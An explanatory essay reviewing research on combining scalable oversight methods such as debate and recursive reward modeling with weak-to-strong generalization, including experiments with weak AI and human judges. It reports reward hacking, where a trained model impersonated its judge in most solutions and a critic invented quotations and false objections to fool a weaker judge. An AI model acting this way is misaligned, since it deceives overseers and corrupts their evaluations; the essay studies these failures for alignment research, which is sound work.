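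Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, tested this method and several others on more realistic data. The methods became less accurate at identifying correct solutions to math problems when some solutions agreed with the user and others didn't, whether or not they were correct. On statements about politics, most methods detected political leaning more readily than truth. Combining several predictors helped only sometimes. The tests were much simpler than Leike's full list of checks and did not include weak-to-strong methods, so the results are stronger evidence against trusting any one simple check than against his whole proposal.

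People contradict themselves, so a model that copied them closely would fail some tests of logic or repeated questioning. A model that had learned a consistent version of their mistakes would be harder to catch. Interpretability seems the most promising check here, because it might show whether the model computed what a program does or predicted what a reviewer would think of it. The impossibility result covers only training that depends on a system's behavior, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a possible source of feedback.

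### The four-OOM estimate

Leike thought that refined versions of existing techniques could plausibly align models up to four OOMs above human level, which means 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute. He divided the distance as follows:

4 OOMs = 1 (plain weak-to-strong training) + 1 to 2 (judging is easier than producing) + 1 to 2 (scalable oversight or other techniques)

The last figure is what oversight would have to contribute for the total to reach four. The post gives no evidence that oversight can contribute that much.

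The figure of one to two orders of magnitude (OOMs) for judging has some support from data. In a footnote, Leike reports that in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, workers' ability to evaluate answers was about two to three OOMs of pretraining compute ahead of their ability to write them. People who could write answers as good as one model's could therefore still judge those of a model with 100 to 1,000 times the compute. Leike uses this observation to support a different remark, that four OOMs might take two or three steps of recursive reward modeling (RRM), but one to two OOMs is a cautious reading of it. However, the workers were generalists judging answers to customers' requests, and the advantage of judging over writing may be smaller in alignment research.

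As an example from research, Leike says he probably would not have thought of weak-to-strong generalization himself, but when Collin Burns proposed it, the team quickly saw that it was worth pursuing. In his talk, he also conceded some exceptions to the general rule, such as cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

The one OOM for plain weak-to-strong training is harder to trace to a measurement. The seven OOMs in the 2023 experiments were the range of model sizes, not the improvement from training. In the most favorable language results, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, so one OOM looks modest. But those results required the confidence loss, and the reward-modeling results were much weaker.

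The sum may also count the same advantage twice, because most scalable oversight techniques already rely on judging being easier than producing. Leike calls this their "common theme" in another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. On the most charitable reading, the first one to two OOMs come from people judging work unaided, and the next one to two come from giving them assistants. These gains are separate but depend on the same principle. On a task where judging is no easier than producing, most of both would disappear, leaving little more than the one OOM from weak-to-strong training. That gain might also shrink when labels improve, as in the example with the two programs.

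Leike called the four-OOM figure "more of a rough educated guess with sizeable error bars" and the whole exercise mostly illustrative. Burns and colleagues use the same number, but as an assumption about how large a gap the first automated researchers would present. Leike added that because models' abilities are so uneven, a model that beats human alignment researchers at every relevant task will probably be far better than them at many of those tasks, and could be more than four OOMs above human level. Even if people managed to align such a model, aligning superintelligence might prove too difficult for it, or impossible, but he expected it to do at least as well as human researchers in the medium term.

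By January 2026 Leike had described a less demanding goal, a model "as good as us at alignment research" that people trust more than themselves to do it well. In theory this requires far less than four orders of magnitude. Uneven abilities are still a problem, because by the time a model matches people at its weakest research skill, it may already be much better than them at the others.

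## Experiments that bear on the combinations

Researchers who combine the two approaches have mostly used some form of scalable oversight to improve a weak supervisor's labels, trained a strong student on the improved labels, and checked whether the student does better. Other experiments test a single premise, such as whether debate helps a weak judge or whether a weakly supervised reward model still works on unfamiliar data.

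### Better labels for the strong student

Sang and colleagues made an early attempt with yes-or-no science questions like those in the 2023 experiments.

The first experiments used ensembles, in which several weak models label the questions together. They show how much a student gains from better labels, but they don't test scalable oversight, because no stronger AI helps with the labeling. In bagging, each weak model trains on a different random sample of the questions. Combining 17 copies of GPT-2-small this way raised the supervisor's accuracy from 66.1 to 68.9 percent. A medium-sized student improved from 65.9 to 67.8 percent, but the largest student stayed at 68.2, slightly below its supervisor. In boosting, each new model is trained mainly on the questions the earlier ones got wrong. The better of two versions raised the supervisor's accuracy from 68.5 to 69.5 percent, but the largest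 student's fell from 68.5 to 67.9.

More accurate labels did not always produce a better student. Two ensembles built from GPT-2-medium had accuracies of 71.9 and 71.4 percent, and students learned more from the less accurate one. Sang and colleagues think that ensemble had more diverse members. That would fit the 2023 finding that students copy some kinds of mistakes more readily than others.

AI assistance worked better. The supervisor, a small chat model called Qwen-1.8B, labeled the questions after reading background information written by an untrained copy of the student, Qwen-7B. The supervisor's accuracy rose from 67.6 to 74.9 percent and the student's from 82.6 to 84.8 percent. Combining the labels from eleven such runs raised these to 76.8 and 85.1 percent. Each time the student gained much less than its supervisor, as expected if it could already ignore many of the supervisor's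 mistakes.

This setup resembles recursive reward modeling combined with weak-to-strong training. But the assistant offered facts instead of criticism and had not been trained to assist. The student also only classified answers, whereas Leike wanted a reward model that could train an agent.

Debate made the labels worse. Two copies of Qwen-7B argued for and against each answer, and the small model judged. Its accuracy was 64.2 percent after one round and 66.7 percent after three, below the 67.6 percent it reached alone, and the student's accuracy fell to about 82 percent. In one case the small model rejected "hydrogen" as the answer to what organic chemistry studies, then accepted it after reading the debate. Sang and colleagues attribute the results to the models, since the debaters had not been trained to follow instructions and the judge struggled with long texts. They also suspect that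 debate works poorly on questions with definite answers, which seems less likely now that debate has helped with mathematics and code.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got a better result by training the weak model to use debates. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued over each question for three turns. Qwen-7B, the weak supervisor, then learned from the questions, the transcripts and the correct labels. The researchers trained four such supervisors, each on a different set of debates, and trained the student, another copy of Qwen-14B, on the average of their predictions. The table gives accuracy in percent. The middle three columns are for the student, trained on labels from different supervisors.

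| Task | Weak supervisor alone | Student, no debate | Student, one debate-trained supervisor | Student, four debate-trained supervisors | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| Commonsense reading (CosmosQA) | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| Human preferences (AnthropicHH) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

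On SciQ, the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose from 44.1 to 76.5 percent, which amounts to a gain of 1.1 points for the student because the gap was only 3.4 points wide. On the preference task, even the model trained on correct labels scored about as well as guessing, so the PGR of 70 percent there means very little. Lang and colleagues measured every PGR from the unaided supervisor's performance, so the figures include both the improvement in the labels and the student's generalization from them.

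Most of the benefit came from using four supervisors. A single debate-trained supervisor improved on plain training by at most 0.2 points. Four supervisors that all read the same debate did only slightly better than one, so the variety of the debates seems to matter. However, the researchers did not run a comparison with four supervisors that had read no arguments. Ordinary bagging might have provided some of the same variety with much less computing power.

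Neither team tested debate plus weak-to-strong training as Leike described it. He wanted people to judge the debates and the strongest model to learn to judge new ones. In both experiments, a weak model judged the debates instead, and the student learned to answer the original questions.

### Debate with weaker judges

Leike's version still depends on the first judgments being good. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this step without training a student. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also read the solver's defense of its own answer without a critic, an arrangement called consultancy. The researchers scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the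 two scores, so approving everything would not earn a good score.

Debate helped in three of five pairings of strong model and judge and made no difference in the other two. The gains were 14 to 16 points, though one shrank to 7 with a simpler prompt. They came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which matters for a reward model because approving a wrong solution teaches the agent to produce more like it.

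Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that distinguished the successful pairings from the failed ones. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also used the most capable models. Elasky and Nakasako had earlier found no benefit with smaller models such as GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano.

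A judge that benefits from a critic can still rely on it too much. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a companion post, reports that in one of the successful pairings the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics are probably wrong more often on harder problems, which would explain some of the difference. The researchers also found that later rounds of rebuttal did not measurably help. Since nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, the result supports RRM's trained critics about as much as it supports debate.

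These judges faced models that had not been trained to persuade them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used training that could teach a model to persuade its judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

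With only the judge, the model soon learned to do that. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which got more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

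Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 without it, and 77.3 for a model trained on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues describe debate as recovering 45 percent of the performance gap, but they measure the gap from the model trained without debate. PGR would be about 0.56 without debate and 0.76 with it if the gap were measured from the judge's own 66.7 percent accuracy at solving the problems, which is closer to the 2023 definition. The more useful result is that accuracy lasted as training continued, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to stop.

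Without a word limit, the critic wrote long critiques and won nearly every debate, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Giving the solver an extra turn to reply partly made up for the weaker judge. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

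Their judge never changed, so this was debate without weak-to-strong training of a judge. A side experiment came close to such training. The researchers trained the strong model on correct labels to judge solutions, and it learned to do so accurately. Leike's combination would replace those labels with a weaker judge's verdicts on debates, and the strong model would have to learn to judge well despite the weaker judge's mistakes.

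### People and the models that stand in for them

All of these judges were language models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared such judges with people. The researchers recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants in each condition started with a false belief about the topic. Every participant gave an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

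People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. It did not improve when they read a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this is a weak comparison, since hearing both sides should work better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. But people also improved on their own first answers, so the weak comparison doesn't explain the whole result. They were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time, so weak-to-strong training would have many errors to correct if it used their answers as labels.

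Among people who had read a debate, including those who went on to discuss it in groups, accuracy was 61.3 percent overall and 75 percent for those who were at least 85 percent confident. This supports Ansh's proposal to train reward models only on confident judgments, though doing so would discard nearly three quarters of the labels. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, also raised accuracy after the debate, to 65.3 percent.

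The paper's title is too broad for its results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, possibly by chance. None of the three small open models improved, and one dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models mostly started at about 85 percent or above, so they had much less to correct than people did. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about the topic. With those instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3 to 60.1 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

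A model told to believe something false may reject a good argument because it is following its instructions, which is different from a person failing to change their mind. The study therefore doesn't establish that people are generally better judges of debates, but it does show that an AI judge can respond quite differently from people, and that two AI judges can differ from each other just as much.

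That weakens the case for using weak models in place of people in experiments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) explicitly used weaker models as stand-ins for human judges, and weak-to-strong experiments make the same substitution when they use a small model as the supervisor. Sang and colleagues' failed debates may reflect the limits of a model with 1.8 billion parameters more than the limits of debate. It is no safer to assume that the successes would carry over to people, because the people in Carro and colleagues' study never faced a debater trained for thousands of rounds to persuade them. Experiments with weak models are still a cheap way to find methods worth trying, but anyone planning to rely on human judgments would need to test those methods with people.

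The mixed results with AI judges apply directly to developers who plan to have each generation of models judge the next. For these developers, the choice of judge matters a good deal.

### Weakly supervised reward models

Several of the eight combinations need a strong reward model trained on weaker labels. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Li et al. (2025) propose improving those labels with SEAM, a method that resembles RRM plus weak-to-strong training. A strong model writes a small decision tree of principles for each example, and a weak model selects the informative parts and makes the final judgment. They report that SEAM worked on six preference datasets.

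SEAM did much worse when another team tested it. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one collection of human or AI preferences and tested them on others that were supposed to measure the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The supervisors had one to two billion parameters and the students eight billion. On HelpSteer3, the data used for training, the weak supervisor scored 74.0 percent, a plainly trained student 75.7, and a student trained with SEAM only 58.4. But on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the same SEAM student scored 62.9 percent and the plainly trained one 54.4. SEAM seems to have changed which preferences the student learned.

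The drop from 75.7 to 54.4 percent shows why a good result on familiar data can mislead. Weak labels were only a small part of the problem, though. Le and colleagues compared each student with a strong model trained on correct labels from the dataset used for the test. Plainly trained students fell short on unfamiliar datasets by an average of 6.37 points, which divides as follows:

6.37 = 5.22 (training on a different dataset) + 1.15 (weak labels)

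A model trained on correct labels from the wrong dataset would have lost most of those points too. Writing better replies or rating them more carefully would not fix that if the conversations were the wrong kind.

The researchers' own method, ANCHOR, reduced the part due to weak labels to 0.23 points. It adds a penalty when training moves the student's internal representations away from those of the pretrained model:

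total loss = weak-label loss + λ × distance from the pretrained representations

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a very small value worked best. This fits the idea that pretraining has already taught the student much of what it needs and that careless training can damage it. ANCHOR did not always help. One student trained on HelpSteer3 still scored 2.6 points below its weak supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

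Changing the dataset doesn't test Leike's open question, which was about optimization. It shows whether a reward model can judge ordinary replies from another source, but an agent trained on the reward model's scores may write replies unlike any in the datasets. The Gemini judge in the mathematics experiment was useful at the start and became unreliable only as the solver learned its weaknesses.

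Le and colleagues tried a mild form of optimization, using their reward models to pick the best of four existing replies. ANCHOR picked the right one about 2 percentage points more often than plain training did. Choosing among only four replies gives very little opportunity to find a flaw in the reward model, and Le and colleagues left full reinforcement learning to future work. Sang, Lang and their colleagues did not train agents against their student models either. So none of these studies shows how a weak-to-strong reward model holds up under the kind of training Leike had in mind.

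### Untested combinations and hard fuzzy tasks

The experiments come close to testing only two of the eight combinations: RRM plus weak-to-strong training and debate plus weak-to-strong training. None tests the version with task decomposition, which Lang and colleagues name as future work. None uses a weak-to-strong acting model as an overseer, applies weak-to-strong training to a model already trained with scalable oversight, divides tasks between the two approaches, or uses either approach to validate a model trained with the other. The missing validation tests are especially unfortunate, because those are the uses Leike defended as not requiring a leap of faith.

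The studies also mostly use tasks whose answers researchers can check. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that his team spent much of 2025 applying scalable oversight to "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer, and made little progress. He says the team doesn't really know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that give a judge more reasoning to work with wouldn't help.

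If that guess is right, the disappointing year is weaker evidence against scalable oversight than it seems. Careful reasoning may well help in judging a research plan, but reliable labels for research plans are hard to get. The guess would also help explain why critics have done well in mathematics, code and logic, where a judge can check an objection to a particular step. But the post gives no experiment that distinguishes this guess from the simpler possibility that the methods don't work on such tasks.

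Leike doubts that this has to hold back automated alignment research, because models could try many ideas, including uninteresting ones, then filter the findings and repeat the most promising experiments. A reader replied that fuzzy judgments occur throughout research, even in decisions about what to plot or which result to mention, so people cannot easily isolate and check them. Repeating an experiment would catch a chance result but not a bad judgment that every copy of the model makes in the same way.
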